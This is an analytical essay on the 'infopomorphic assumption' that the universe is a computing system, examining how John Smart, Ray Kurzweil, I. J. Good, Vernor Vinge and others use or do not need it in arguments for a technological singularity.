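# The infopomorphic assumption: the universe as a computing system in arguments for a technological singularity

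## What the assumption says and where it comes from

The infopomorphic assumption is the premise that the universe is a computing system, in which every physical structure processes information and exists to do so. The name comes from the futurist John Smart, who in 1999 started SingularityWatch.com, a website on accelerating technical change. Edge's *John Smart* describes him as a "developmental systems theorist". Smart thought the idea of a technological singularity, a supposed future point at which machine intelligence makes technical change too fast or too strange for people to follow, rests on this premise. If he was right, an argument for the singularity needs support from physics and metaphysics as well as from computer science.

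In a 2018 article for the journal *Information*, the philosopher Viorel Guliciuc quotes Smart as holding that three kinds of singularity (computational, developmental and technological) all assume "the proposition of the universe-as-a-computing-system". Under this assumption, "information processing is both a process and purpose intrinsic to all physical structures", and the relations between some of these structures "can occasionally undergo irreversible, accelerating discontinuities". Logan and Braga (2020) reprinted the article in *AI and the Singularity*, a collection of essays for and against the idea of a singularity.

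The word "infopomorphic" is rare. Guliciuc sometimes writes "infomorphic" instead, and Smart's *What is the Singularity?* (2001), which introduced the singularity to general readers, doesn't use the word. Physicists, computer pioneers and philosophers have proposed versions of the idea since the 1960s, mostly without a singularity in mind.

Smart's sentence combines several claims that a reader could accept or reject separately. One is that information processing is a *process* in all physical structures, which is a claim about what happens in the world. "Intrinsic" makes this a strong claim, because it means that the processing goes on in a thing whether or not anyone reads it. A sundial gives the time only to somebody who reads it, so giving the time is not intrinsic to the sundial. "All" extends the claim to gas clouds and gravel as well as brains and microchips. Smart also says that information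 processing is a *purpose* of these structures. This is a different type of claim, because a thing can do something constantly without that being its purpose, as a heart does when it makes a thumping noise.

The clause about discontinuities is qualified by "can", "occasionally" and "certain", so a person could accept the whole assumption and still doubt that any particular discontinuity is coming. The clause also doesn't follow from the rest of the assumption, because a universe that computed at a steady pace forever would still be a computing system.

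Guliciuc argued that debates about the singularity cannot at present establish whether the singularity hypothesis is true or false, because the hypothesis ultimately depends on the infopomorphic assumption, which is still under debate. This inference works only if the hypothesis does depend on the assumption, and on that point Guliciuc followed Smart without adding an argument of his own.

### Smart's three singularities

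Smart gave a talk at Stanford in May 2003, and Chou, who was in the audience, published his notes on it as *Understanding the Singularity*. The notes list six kinds of singularity. Mathematical singularities (equations that run to infinity), physical ones (phase transitions, as when water freezes) and cosmological ones (black holes, the Big Bang) are more or less standard scientific usage. Smart tied the other three to the idea of the universe as a computing system.

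A computational singularity is a break in the universe considered as a computing system. Smart linked it with unknowability, the idea that minds before the break cannot model what comes after. A developmental singularity is the end point of a convergent process of accelerating change, which the universe approaches somewhat as an embryo approaches its adult form. *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) includes a definition from another of Smart's websites, which describes a technological singularity as a permanent and irreversible phase change in which technology becomes autonomous in its own development, surpasses humans in mental complexity, or improves itself in what looks to us like an instant. Smart expected that if one of these singularities came first, the others would soon follow. He did not accept, in his definition of the technological singularity or in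 his 2001 introduction, that events afterwards must be incomprehensible to existing humans.

These definitions bear on Guliciuc's inference. Chou's entry for the computational singularity is "the universe-as-computing-system", which is the assumption itself and hardly an event, so this kind of singularity depends on the assumption by definition. The technological singularity doesn't appear to depend on it, because the definition in Danaylov's list concerns what machines on Earth might come to do, not stones or stars. Showing a dependence would require examining the arguments for expecting such machines.

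### Information and computation

"Information" has at least three meanings that matter here. Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, supplied the most exact of them in 1948. His measure is the uncertainty that a message removes, given a fixed set of alternatives. Where the alternatives have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the average information per message, in bits, is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

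A fair coin gives one bit of information per toss, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten gives only about 0.47 bits because the result is easier to predict.

The number of bits depends on which alternatives one counts, and Philosophy Now's *An Itsy Bitsy Universe* uses this to object to the idea of a computing universe. A coin at rest delivers one bit only if somebody has sorted the outcomes into heads and tails. A coin can fly in innumerable ways, and the essay argues that without a conscious subject whose interests pick out some of them, nature contains no definite number of bits. This seems right about coins but is less convincing about, say, the spin of an electron, where any single measurement has exactly two possible results and nobody had to choose that number.

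Physicists have a second sense of information, which they call entropy. Ludwig Boltzmann's formula is S = k ln W, where W is the number of microscopic arrangements that would look the same from outside and k is a constant of nature. Suppose one gas molecule sits in the left half of a box behind a partition, and someone removes the partition. The molecule now has twice as many places to be, so the entropy rises by k ln 2, and an observer lacks the answer to one yes-or-no question, whether the molecule is in the left half. Leo Szilard arrived at the same quantity in 1929 as the average entropy that a yes-or-no measurement produces, as Brewminate recounts. Physicists can assign entropy in this sense to any lump of matter.

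In everyday speech, though, information is about something and means something to someone. The word "gift" means a present to an English reader and poison to a German one. By Shannon's measure, its four letters carry the same number of bits for both readers, provided they find the letters equally surprising. Shannon left meaning out on purpose, because engineers don't need it to design a telephone line.

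The blog Evolving Thoughts complains that people have confused such senses of "information" since the mid-twentieth century, when Shannon's theory of communication and Norbert Wiener's theory of control, both from 1948, joined the theory of computing machines that Alan Turing had developed in the 1930s. The complaint has some force against Smart's sentence. The claim that all physical structures carry information is most plausible in the sense of entropy, where it is close to trivial. But the claim that information processing is a purpose is most plausible in the sense of meaning, where there are living things or people whose purposes it serves, so establishing the first claim does not establish the second.

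Information is also an odd candidate for a physical ingredient. IAI's *The Code of the Cosmos* points out that information is not an observable, as a particle's velocity is, and that very different systems can hold the same bit. A coin, a magnet and a switch can all hold it. One could conclude that information is something over and above the matter that carries it, or equally that "the same bit" is just our way of grouping unlike material states. The observation by itself does not decide between these readings.

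The standard definition of computation is Turing's, from 1936. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of instructions. For each internal state and each symbol under the head, the table specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. For example, a machine that adds one to a number needs only two instructions. The number is written as a row of strokes, and the head starts at the left end. If the square has a stroke on it, the machine leaves it alone and moves right. If the square is blank, the machine writes a stroke and stops, so a row of three strokes becomes a row of four. Turing argued that some machine of this kind can carry out anything a clerk could work out by following fixed rules with pencil and paper.

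In his 2001 introduction, Smart explained computation differently, as "forming an encoded internal representation of the laws or information of the external environment". Turing's adding machine does not obviously do that, since a row of strokes need not represent anything outside the machine, though a bacterium that tracks the sugar around it arguably does. Many physical structures would seem to fail this condition, yet Smart counted atoms and molecules among the things that meet it.

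### Five claims about a falling stone

People who call the universe a computer may mean any of at least five things, and it is easy to defend a weaker claim while relying on a stronger one. The example of a stone dropped from 20 metres is enough to distinguish them. If we ignore air resistance and round gravitational acceleration to 10 metres per second squared, the stone lands after two seconds.

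The weakest is the *description claim*, that we can usefully describe physical systems in terms of information. An observer measuring the stone's height to the nearest centimetre has 2,001 possible readings, and eleven bits are enough to number them, since 2¹¹ is 2,048. Hardly anyone would dispute this claim, which commits us to nothing about the stone except that it has a height.

The *simulation claim* is that a computer could in principle reproduce the behaviour of any physical system to any desired accuracy. This is easy to check for the stone. A program can advance in small time steps, at each step moving the stone at its current speed and then increasing the speed. With steps of a tenth of a second, the program calculates a drop of 19 metres in two seconds. Steps of a hundredth give 19.9 metres and steps of a thousandth give 19.99, approaching the true 20. Whether everything in nature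 can be simulated this way is a hard mathematical and physical question. Even if it can, the program and the stone would still be two different things, because running the program doesn't make anything fall.

According to the *process claim*, every physical system computes, whether or not anyone uses or describes it as a computer. Philosophers call this view pancomputationalism. A defender would say that a falling stone takes its starting height h as an input and computes its landing time √(2h/g) as an output, so a drop of 20 metres gives about 2 seconds. A critic would answer that we chose to treat the height as the input and the time as the output, and that the stone merely fell. Most of the philosophical dispute is about what must be true of an object, apart from our choices, for it to count as computing.

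The *substance claim* holds that the physical world consists of information, not matter and energy. On this view, "stone" is our word for a pattern of bits that changes in a lawful way, rather than for an object with a mass and a position that we can also describe in bits.

The last claim, the *purpose claim*, is that information processing is what physical structures are for, or the direction in which the universe develops. The first half seems strange when applied to the stone, because it is hard to name anything that would count as the stone doing its job badly. The second half is easier to take seriously. The universe as a whole might move towards more and better information processing even if most stones in it contributed nothing, just as a country can grow richer while many of its citizens do not.

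The claims are ordered by boldness, but each does not always include the one before it. Someone could accept the process claim without the simulation claim by holding that the universe computes in a way no Turing machine could imitate. Someone could also think that the universe has a direction towards intelligence and that it consists of ordinary matter.

Smart explicitly makes the process claim and the purpose claim, including the harder half of the latter, that purpose is intrinsic to *all* physical structures and not only to the universe as a whole. The description claim follows. He makes the simulation claim only if "computing system" means something a Turing machine could imitate, which his sentence leaves open. His 2001 introduction counts against the substance claim, because he wrote there that information "arises out of and controls" the reorganization of matter and energy, and what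 arises out of matter can hardly be what matter consists of. An article list of the Acceleration Studies Foundation names three hypotheses that he set out later. The least specific of these, the Informational Physical Universe, treats informational and physical processes as equally fundamental, so it does not make information the basis of everything else either.

In *The Physical World as a Virtual Reality* (2007), the information systems researcher Brian Whitworth gave a shorter list. In a *calculable* universe, information processing could simulate physical reality. In a *calculating* universe, physical reality uses information processing, at least to some degree. In a *calculated* universe, information processing outside the physical world produces it, as a computer produces the landscape of a video game. The calculable universe corresponds closely to the simulation claim. The calculating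 universe resembles the process claim but is more cautious, because it does not require that everything computes. The calculated universe has no counterpart among the five claims. The substance claim differs from it because it is about what the world consists of and does not require a machine elsewhere to run it. Whitworth's list has nothing like the purpose claim.

Whitworth took his hypotheses to be cumulative, each requiring the one before. He noticed that this makes them a slippery slope, because a reader who grants that the world is calculable may feel pulled towards thinking that it calculates, and then that something calculates it. The pull is only psychological, since being calculable does not imply being calculated, just as a good weather model does not show that the weather is a program.

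### Where the idea comes from

Konrad Zuse, the German engineer who built one of the first programmable computers, proposed in 1967 that the universe runs as a computation, and expanded the proposal into a short book, *Rechnender Raum* ("Calculating Space"), two years later. His model was the cellular automaton, a grid of cells that each have a few possible states. All the cells change together in discrete steps, and one fixed rule determines each cell's new state from its old state and those of its neighbours. Zuse suggested that particles might be patterns that travel across such a grid. This version of the process claim is definite enough to risk being proved wrong, because a world built on a grid ought to differ somewhere from a continuous one.

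Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist at MIT, developed the proposal from the 1970s on. In 1982 he and Tommaso Toffoli showed that idealized billiard balls can compute. If a ball on a given path stands for 1 and an empty path for 0, collisions perform the operations of logic. This shows that suitably arranged matter can compute, but not that all matter does. Fredkin went much further in his later essays, supposing that space, time and every physical quantity are discrete, and that the engine that runs the universe is outside it, in a place he called "Other". This view is close to Whitworth's calculated universe.

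The physicist John Wheeler reached a similar-sounding view from quantum mechanics, in which a particle often has no definite value of a property until somebody measures it. He asked what such a particle could be apart from the results of measurement. His 1989 slogan, "it from bit", meant that every particle and field, and even space and time, derive their existence from the yes-or-no results of measurements. One may well doubt the step from quantum mechanics to a world of bits. Wheeler's bits also need measurements to bring them about, whereas Zuse's grid would go on computing in an empty universe. Evolving Thoughts' *Descartes before the horse* gives an uncharitable version of Wheeler's reasoning, in which physicists can describe the state of the universe clearly, whatever one can describe clearly has an information content, and the universe is therefore made from information. That argument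 is plainly bad because it moves from the description claim to the substance claim with nothing in between, and by the same reasoning a cake would be made from its recipe. The argument is also not quite Wheeler's, since he started from physics rather than from the mere possibility of description.

Stephen Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science* (2002) brought cellular automata to a wide audience. Its main examples are very simple rules for rows of black and white cells. Some of these rules produce very complex patterns, and one of them, rule 110, can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. Wolfram generalized from such cases to a "principle of computational equivalence", which holds that almost all processes that are not obviously simple are computations of equal sophistication. This supports the process claim but is hard to reconcile with the purpose claim. If a turbulent stream already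 computes at the same level as a brain, the universe does not gain sophistication by developing brains, and any direction in its development would have to be towards something else, such as speed or usefulness.

Seth Lloyd, who works on quantum computers at MIT, stated the process claim most compactly. "Every physical system registers information," he said in Edge's *The Computational Universe*, and a system processes that information just by evolving in time. He added that he had come to think this way since he began building quantum computers. This may make a reader cautious, because people who work with a tool all day tend to see its likeness elsewhere. But Lloyd went on to make the idea quantitative by calculating how many operations the universe could have performed.

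Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic is the assumption's most persistent advocate among philosophers. Her info-computationalism holds that the physical universe is fundamentally an informational structure and that computation is how that structure changes. This combines the substance claim with the process claim and makes the process claim true almost by definition, because if every structure is information and every change of information is computation, then everything that changes computes. In a paper on what she calls computing nature, she defended pancomputationalism as a "sound scientific strategy" but denied that panpsychism, the view that everything has some degree of mind, is one. A strategy can be sound even if its assumptions are false, as when astronomers got excellent results by treating planets as points.

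The idea has lately found supporters in the AI industry too. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has speculated that information might be as fundamental as mass and energy. The philosopher of physics John D. Norton disagrees. Supporters rely on the supposed thermodynamic effects of information, but Norton argues that bringing information and computing into the analysis of heat complicates it and adds nothing.

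None of these writers needed the claim that the universe has a purpose, and that part of the assumption comes from biology. Smart's *Evo Devo Universe?* (2009), a chapter in a NASA volume on culture and the cosmos, proposes to extend cosmology with ideas from evolutionary developmental biology, the study of how evolution and the growth of embryos shape each other. Evolution is experimental and its results are unpredictable, while development is conservative and converges on a predictable form. Identical twins show both, since they grow up alike in most respects but have different fingerprints. Smart suspected that the universe has both kinds of process and that intelligence belongs to the predictable kind. In *The Goodness of the Universe* (Centauri Dreams, 2021), he argued that if our universe is a replicating system in some larger environment, then it plausibly develops as organisms do.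 The catalogue entry for another of his works, *Humanity Rising*, lists "teleology" and "universal purpose" among its subjects, so he probably used the word "purpose" deliberately. An embryo develops towards an adult because its ancestors reproduced and selection kept the programmes that worked, so the universe would also need ancestors to have a purpose in that sense.

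## Singularity arguments that rest on a computing universe

Smart's 2001 argument for the singularity made no use of embryos or ancestral universes. It was a reply to people who thought that technical progress must level off. Bacteria in a dish multiply faster and faster until they run short of food, and then their growth slows to nothing, so a graph of their numbers looks like a stretched letter S. Some social theorists expected the same of technology. A favourite example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors that fit on a chip, since transistors cannot shrink forever. Smart accepted this, and expected engineers to reach the limit around 2010. He still called such objections "astonishingly irrelevant" to the growth of information processing as a whole. He gave his reasons in a few sentences of prose, which one can lay out like this:

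1. Throughout the history of the universe, information processing has moved from one material to another, and each new material has needed less space, time, energy and matter for a given computation.
2. Atoms, genes, brains, cultures and machines are all information-processing systems, so their histories are stages in the growth of one thing.
3. Limits on growth belong to particular materials.
4. Information processing can therefore escape any such limit by moving to another material.
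5. It will continue to do so, and each move will make it faster.
6. Technical change will therefore go on accelerating until, to human beings, it seems instantaneous.

The infopomorphic assumption enters at premise 2, but we don't need it to compare different kinds of computer. If each kind of calculating machine improves a thousandfold before it levels off and a new kind takes over, three kinds in a row give a billionfold improvement. Smart counted five kinds in the history of computers: mechanical, electromechanical, vacuum tube, transistor and integrated circuit. We can put all five on one graph without any theory of the universe, because they all perform calculations that we can count per second.

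Atoms, genes, brains and chips have no obvious unit in common. Without one, a writer can place their separate histories end to end but cannot draw a single curve from the early universe to the present. Smart's premise that everything processes information provides the unit. If the premise holds, information processing is what grows in all these histories, and the levelling off of any one of them does not end the overall rise.

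### Two meanings of "computation"

Whether this works depends on what counts as computation. Smart's own definition requires an encoded internal representation of the environment. This is narrower than the process claim, but it allows a rough comparison between some of the epochs. For example, a species can represent in its genes the fact that a certain berry is poisonous, as an inborn dislike of the taste, but only after many generations in which the animals that liked it died. An animal with a good brain can learn this fact from one bad meal, and a person can learn it in two seconds from somebody else. The time needed falls at each step, as Smart said it would.

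The problem is his first epoch, atoms and molecules, which hardly seem to represent anything. A defender might say that an atom that has absorbed light represents that light because its state has changed. By that standard a dented bucket represents the stone that hit it, and the word "encoded" means little.

The obvious way to repair Smart's argument is to adopt Lloyd's broader definition, under which any change counts as processing. In Lloyd's example on Edge, describing how every atom in an inchworm is jiggling would take roughly Avogadro's number of bits, about 6 × 10²³. Atoms now qualify as information processors, but so does a pebble, and a pebble as heavy as the inchworm has roughly as many bits. On this measure, the appearance of worms or brains added very little, and the rising curve becomes nearly flat. Neither definition both includes all physical structures and produces the trend.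 Smart's argument looks strong only if we read premise 1 with the narrow definition and premise 2 with the broad one.

Smart said that each epoch needed less space and matter than the last to represent or perform a computation. Even among living things, whether this holds depends on what one measures. The step from genes to brains fits the claim if one measures speed of learning, but storage became less dense. In *The Intelligent Universe*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2002) put the human genome at about 800 million bytes and the contents of a brain at thousands of trillions of bytes. One copy of the genome weighs about 3.5 trillionths of a gram and a brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, so DNA stores roughly a hundred million times more per gram.

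Without the process claim, Smart can still cite the history of calculating machines, and perhaps a looser history of learning that starts with life. These could give modest support to a forecast that some new technology will follow the integrated circuit. Five kinds of machine in about a century, all built by one species with much the same reasons for wanting faster ones, are weaker evidence than a regularity that had held since the first atoms would be.

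There is also a gap between premise 3 and step 4 that doesn't depend on definitions. A traveller who changes from a horse to a train to a rocket escapes the top speed of each vehicle, but not the speed of light. Likewise, some limits on computing may apply to every material. Smart apparently disagreed in his 2003 talk, since Chou noted down that everything has limits "except computation". The notes give two reasons why living populations stop growing: they run out of resources in their niche, or similar competitors crowd them. Smart's idea seems to be that a more efficient kind of computing system leaves the niche and finds no competitors in the next one. But by 2009 he was writing, in *Evo Devo Universe?*, that acceleration "cannot continue forever in a universe of finite physical resources and dimensions". This does not rule out a singularity, because the final limit could be far above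 anything a human can follow. It does mean that S-curves are relevant after all, and that physicists need to find out where the limit is.

### Kurzweil's six epochs

Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) tells a similar history in six epochs. The Immanent Frame, a website on religion and secular thought, sorts them by where the information is: in atomic structures, then in DNA, then in patterns of neurons, then in technological designs. In the fifth epoch, which is the Singularity itself, technology merges with human intelligence. In the sixth the universe "wakes up", as intelligence saturates its matter. Kurzweil had given reasons for most of this sequence in his 2002 talk, and they come to roughly the following:

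1. Evolution uses each capability it creates to create the next one, so it speeds up.
2. Technology continues biological evolution by other means.
3. Technology will therefore keep speeding up, with one kind of machine replacing another as each reaches its limit.
4. Machines will overtake the combined computing power of human brains, and by studying the brain engineers will learn how to make them intelligent.
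5. This intelligence will keep growing, by using matter more finely and by using more of it.
6. It will therefore eventually fill the universe.

This argument is better than Smart's in one respect, because premise 1 describes a mechanism. DNA recorded the results of earlier evolution, so later organisms could build on what had succeeded. The Cambrian explosion, which established the basic body plans of animals, then took only tens of millions of years, where earlier stages had taken billions. Once the body plans existed, brains could evolve further. Kurzweil saw the same pattern in engineering. People designed the first computers with pencils and screwdrivers, whereas by 2002 a designer set some high-level parameters and software generated twelve levels of detail below them.

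The mechanism does not apply to the first epoch, since atoms do not record the results of experiments and use them to produce better atoms. Kurzweil did not claim that they do. He described the universe as mostly "dumb matter", controlled by fairly simple mechanical processes. He also complained that Wolfram's account of a computing universe leaves out how intelligent things arise, because cellular automata can run for a very long time without becoming more complex in any sense that interested him. For that, he said, "You need evolution." So in Kurzweil's view a computing universe is not enough for a singularity. It doesn't seem necessary either, because removing the epoch of atoms would leave all his predictions about computers unchanged.

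Of the five claims, premise 4 needs only a small part of the simulation claim. Kurzweil estimated that all human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second, a number that hardly changes. Machines in 2002 performed millions of times fewer, but their total was growing exponentially, and he expected it to match the human total in the 2020s. The comparison matters only if a computer can do what a brain does. Kurzweil's forecast would be unaffected even if no computer could reproduce the behaviour of, say, a black hole.

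The idea that intelligence will fill the universe requires only that matter can be turned into computers, not that the process claim is true. Engineers make chips from silicon, which is found in sand, but this does not show that sand was already computing.

Kurzweil put a date on the last step. He estimated that computing capacity grows at least a thousandfold every decade, and therefore by a factor of 10⁹⁰ in thirty decades. Lloyd had estimated that the particles of the universe amount to about 10⁹⁰ bits, so Kurzweil concluded that intelligence could saturate the universe within 300 years. However, this compares the growth factor of a rate of calculation with an amount of information, which is a different kind of quantity. Kurzweil acknowledged that the date also requires some way around the speed of light, which he called a conjecture. Without it, he expected intelligence to saturate only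 the solar system, sometime in the 22nd century. The calculation needs only the description claim, because it just counts bits.

Kurzweil also relies on a common quantity like Smart's. He said that the rate of "paradigm shifts" doubles about every ten years, and admitted that this is harder to measure than the price of computing. The figure makes sense only if the appearance of body plans, the printing press and the transistor are events of the same kind and can be counted together.

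The Immanent Frame's essay calls views like Kurzweil's "informatic" cosmologies. It describes as striking the increase of order and complexity in them, in contrast with the old fear that the universe will run down. The idea of a computing universe doesn't guarantee this increase, because a computer that is overwriting its memory with noise is still computing.

### Smart's nested hypotheses

In later work, Smart tries to supply the missing direction. *Evo Devo Universe?* presents three nested hypotheses, each more specific and more speculative than the one around it. The outermost is that the universe is "a purposeful information processing system". Smart called this the informational computational universe in the printed chapter of 2009, and the Acceleration Studies Foundation's *Articles and Books* calls it the informational physical universe. The middle hypothesis adds that the universe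 both evolves and develops, and the innermost is the developmental singularity.

Smart's outermost hypothesis is more or less the infopomorphic assumption, and he nearly used the word when he called its central assumptions and biases "info-morphic" and not anthropomorphic. He assembled it from other people's ideas, including the Church–Turing thesis, which in his wording says that a Turing machine can perform any physically computable process. He also drew on the "final" anthropic principle of the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler, which says that intelligent information processing must emerge in the universe and then persist. The Church–Turing thesis is related to the simulation claim and has no bearing on purpose. Barrow and Tipler's principle is a version of the purpose claim and would be no more likely if Turing machines could imitate everything. Good evidence for one part of the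 hypothesis therefore does not support the rest.

Smart was also more cautious than he had been in 2001. He declined to define information or computation, saying there was no commonly accepted theory of either. He wrote that we need not assume the universe is in essence computational, only that the analogy may help us understand it. *Evo Devo Universe?* drops the hyphen from "evo-devo" to separate his speculative philosophy from the legitimate biology.

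His caution is commendable, but it weakens the arguments that depend on the assumption. If the computing universe is an analogy, only the description claim remains, and a useful description is a poor guide to what must happen next. Physicists once found it useful to compare the atom with a solar system, but it would have been a mistake to infer that electrons have every feature of planets, such as moons.

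Smart gave two reasons for treating information as fundamental, besides one that he described as unhelpful. The first is that complexity seems to have built up smoothly over the history of the universe. The second is that the production of information is one of a small group of processes that have kept accelerating for about six billion years. Both reasons appeal to the trend that he wanted the hypothesis to explain. It is reasonable to infer a cause from its effects, but testing the hypothesis requires a prediction about something other than those effects.

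### From denser computers to black holes

The developmental singularity is such a prediction. Smart proposed that intelligent life will produce, very soon by cosmic standards, a computing system that resembles a black hole. The argument has five steps:

1. The most advanced computation has always moved into structures that are smaller, faster and denser in energy and matter.
2. This process ends, at the limit of what physics allows, in something like a black hole.
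3. Universes reproduce through black holes, and their offspring resemble them with small variations.
4. Intelligence helps a universe to reproduce, so selection favours universes that reliably produce it.
5. Our universe will therefore develop intelligence that reaches black-hole density, where it plays a part in producing the next universe.

Smart calls the trend in premise 1 STEM compression, where STEM stands for space, time, energy and matter. The leading edge of complexity has moved from matter spread throughout the universe to galaxies, then to stars, to planets with life, to cities, and soon perhaps to machines. For energy, he used the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson's measure, which is the energy that flows through each gram of a system every second. Its great advantage is that one can measure it without deciding what information is, but it does not track computation very well. For example,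 Chou's notes from the 2003 talk give a human brain about 150,000 ergs per second per gram and a jet engine about 100 million.

Premise 3 comes from the physicist Lee Smolin, who proposed in 1992 that what collapses inside a black hole may "bounce" and start a new universe, with physical constants slightly different from those of its parent. Universes that make many black holes would have many descendants. According to Smart, simple simulations of eight of the roughly twenty constants suggested that our universe is well suited to making black holes. A purpose like an embryo's requires ancestors, and Smolin's proposal would supply them. But that purpose would be to make black holes, which collapsing stars do without anyone's help.

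Premise 4 is the first to involve intelligence. The cosmologist Edward Harrison had published a version of it in 1995, suggesting that intelligent beings might create universes. Smart thought this gave them too much power. In his version, they can make only small changes to the next universe, much as no animal can redesign the way its embryos grow. No mind survives into the next universe except as a kind of seed. In biology, small advantages add up over many generations, so premise 4 could still be true. But the less intelligence contributes, the less reason there is to think that universes exist in order to produce it.

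This argument requires only the easier half of the purpose claim, that the universe as a whole has a direction. Without it, we still have a trend towards density and an extreme at which the trend would end, but these are not enough to show that anything will reach the extreme. For example, people have built ever taller towers for thousands of years, but that trend doesn't show that a tower will reach the Moon.

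### Turning inward or spreading outward

The transcension hypothesis applies the same reasoning to other civilizations. Smart presented it at a Royal Society conference in 2010 and restated it in his 2021 article. It holds that advanced civilizations everywhere move into "inner space", becoming smaller and denser, instead of travelling to the stars. At the physical limit they would enter regions like black holes, which might allow them to meet all the others that had done the same. The hypothesis grew out of a 2002 article on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we see no other civilizations although the universe seems to have had plenty of time and room for them. Smart's explanation is that they have moved into inner space, where we cannot see them.

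Kurzweil predicted nearly the opposite from much the same history. He agreed that computing moves into ever finer matter, but he expected a barrier somewhere below the scale of the atom, after which intelligence would mostly spread outward. He thought a civilization only slightly ahead of ours would need a few hundred years to transform its region of the sky, and since we see no sign of this, he concluded that we are probably the first. Both predictions extend the same progression from atoms to genes, brains and machines, and the assumption that the universe computes does not help to choose between them.

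A civilization has ordinary reasons to make its computers small, and they hold even without the purpose claim. Even at the speed of light, a signal takes a nanosecond to cross a circuit board 30 centimetres wide, but only a hundredth of that to cross a three-millimetre chip. But a civilization with tiny computers could still send out ships, to collect energy or out of curiosity. To explain why we detect no civilizations anywhere in the sky, Smart has to assume that nearly all of them turn inward and stay there. He bases this on the idea that turning inward is a stage of development, like growing up, that civilizations do not choose.

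It is hard to say what would count against that idea. One reader of the 2021 article objected that the "arc of progress" broke off for more than a thousand years after the fall of the Western Roman Empire. Smart replied that the particular organizations that made up Rome fell, but the network of civilization did not fall much. The same reader thought that adults become predictable because of their culture, not development, and Smart answered that culture adds evolutionary variety to a developmental plan. If anything predictable counts as development and anything else as evolution, every possible history fits. Smart's rule of thumb that complex systems are about 95 per cent evolutionary and 5 per cent developmental makes the idea even harder to test, because it allows a developmental pattern to exist where the record looks like noise.

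Smart admitted that there is "little science today to prove or disprove such beliefs". In *The Beginning and the End*, the philosopher Clément Vidal (2013) calls a speculation scientific if we have strong reasons to think that future observations will support or refute it, and philosophical if it extrapolates from science to answer a philosophical problem. Vidal is unlikely to be hostile to Smart's ideas, since he founded a research community with Smart in 2008 and has himself written about black holes as attractors for intelligence. Giordano Bruno's idea that there are other solar systems was a philosophical speculation until better telescopes made it a scientific one, and in 1992 astronomers reported the first planets outside our solar system. The transcension hypothesis is at best a philosophical speculation, as Bruno's idea was in his time, because the empty sky it predicts is also what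 we would see if no other civilizations had ever existed.

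## Singularity arguments that need less

If every argument for a technological singularity resembled Smart's, anyone who doubted that the universe computes would have reason to doubt them all. Guliciuc thought that the arguments do share this weakness. His inference has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The hypothesis of a technological singularity rests on the infopomorphic assumption.
2. Scholars still dispute the assumption.
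3. Debates about the hypothesis therefore cannot show, for now, whether it is true or false.

This objection is partly right, because an argument cannot make its conclusion more certain than its premises. Someone who expects a singularity only because of Smart's trend from atoms to microchips should be no surer of the singularity than of the trend. Guliciuc also made a separate objection, that believers in accelerating change see patterns that are not there.

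Even if we grant premise 1, only half of the conclusion follows. Nobody can prove the hypothesis true while a premise it needs is in dispute, but someone could still prove it false, for example by discovering that machines cannot improve on human designs beyond a certain point.

Premise 1 is the bigger problem, because "rests on" is ambiguous. If it means that the hypothesis can be true only if the assumption is, the premise is wrong under the definition in Danaylov's list. That definition concerns only machines, so a singularity could happen in a universe where only brains and machines compute.

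Guliciuc might have meant instead that everyone's reasons for expecting a singularity include the assumption. He used Kurzweil as his main example because Smart had called Kurzweil the most eloquent advocate of the idea. But Kurzweil's predictions about computers would be the same without the epoch of atoms. One good argument that doesn't use the assumption is enough to refute premise 1 in this sense, and there are several.

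Logan and Braga, who edited the collection that includes Guliciuc's article, didn't rely on the assumption either. They defined the singularity as the notion that computers with artificial intelligence can exceed human intelligence. They agreed with Guliciuc that nobody can reach a conclusion yet, but their reason was that AI research was in its infancy and had produced more wishful thinking than trustworthy data. Better data could remove that obstacle even if philosophers never agreed on whether the universe is a computing system.

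### Good's machine and Vinge's four routes

The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known of these arguments in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being. Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, in which machines would design ever better machines and leave human intelligence far behind.

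Good's argument consists of a definition, a fact about what engineers do, and an inference. It doesn't assume that stones and stars compute, and the machine need not even be a computer. If somebody grew a very large brain in a vat and it worked out how to grow a better one, the argument would still apply.

The inference has a gap, though. An explosion requires skill at design to increase from one generation to the next, but a machine might design a more intelligent successor that was no better at design. Similarly, a chess teacher may train pupils who play better than she does but are no better at teaching, and their own pupils may play worse than they do.

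Good's argument may not have needed growth to last long. According to *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, his point was more about how the explosion would begin than how far it would go or how fast it would later be. He thought a machine at the human level would soon lead to one well above it. This is more modest than Smart's 2001 argument, which needed growth to escape every limit. Good was wrong about the date, since he thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

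Vernor Vinge (1993), a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, thought there were at least four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent. A large network might do so together with its users. A person might become so closely connected to a computer that we could reasonably call the person superhumanly intelligent. Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect. Once any of these had happened, he expected greater intelligence to drive progress, including the creation of still greater intelligence.

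The biological route needs no claim about computers, let alone about a computing universe. The route through closer connections between people and computers needs very little. Vinge thought it was probably easier than building an intelligent machine from nothing, because human evolution has already solved the hardest problems. He suggested that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test. That combination works whether or not the person's brain is a computer.

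Some of Vinge's language sounds infopomorphic. He wrote that in natural selection "the world acts as its own simulator", and he mentioned the biologist Lynn Margulis's vision of the biosphere as a data processor. But his point about natural selection doesn't require nature to be a computer. Animals mostly adapt as fast as some of them die and others reproduce, whereas a person can work out that a bridge will collapse without standing on it. Vinge expected a similar gain in speed from machines that could do this kind of thinking much faster than we do.

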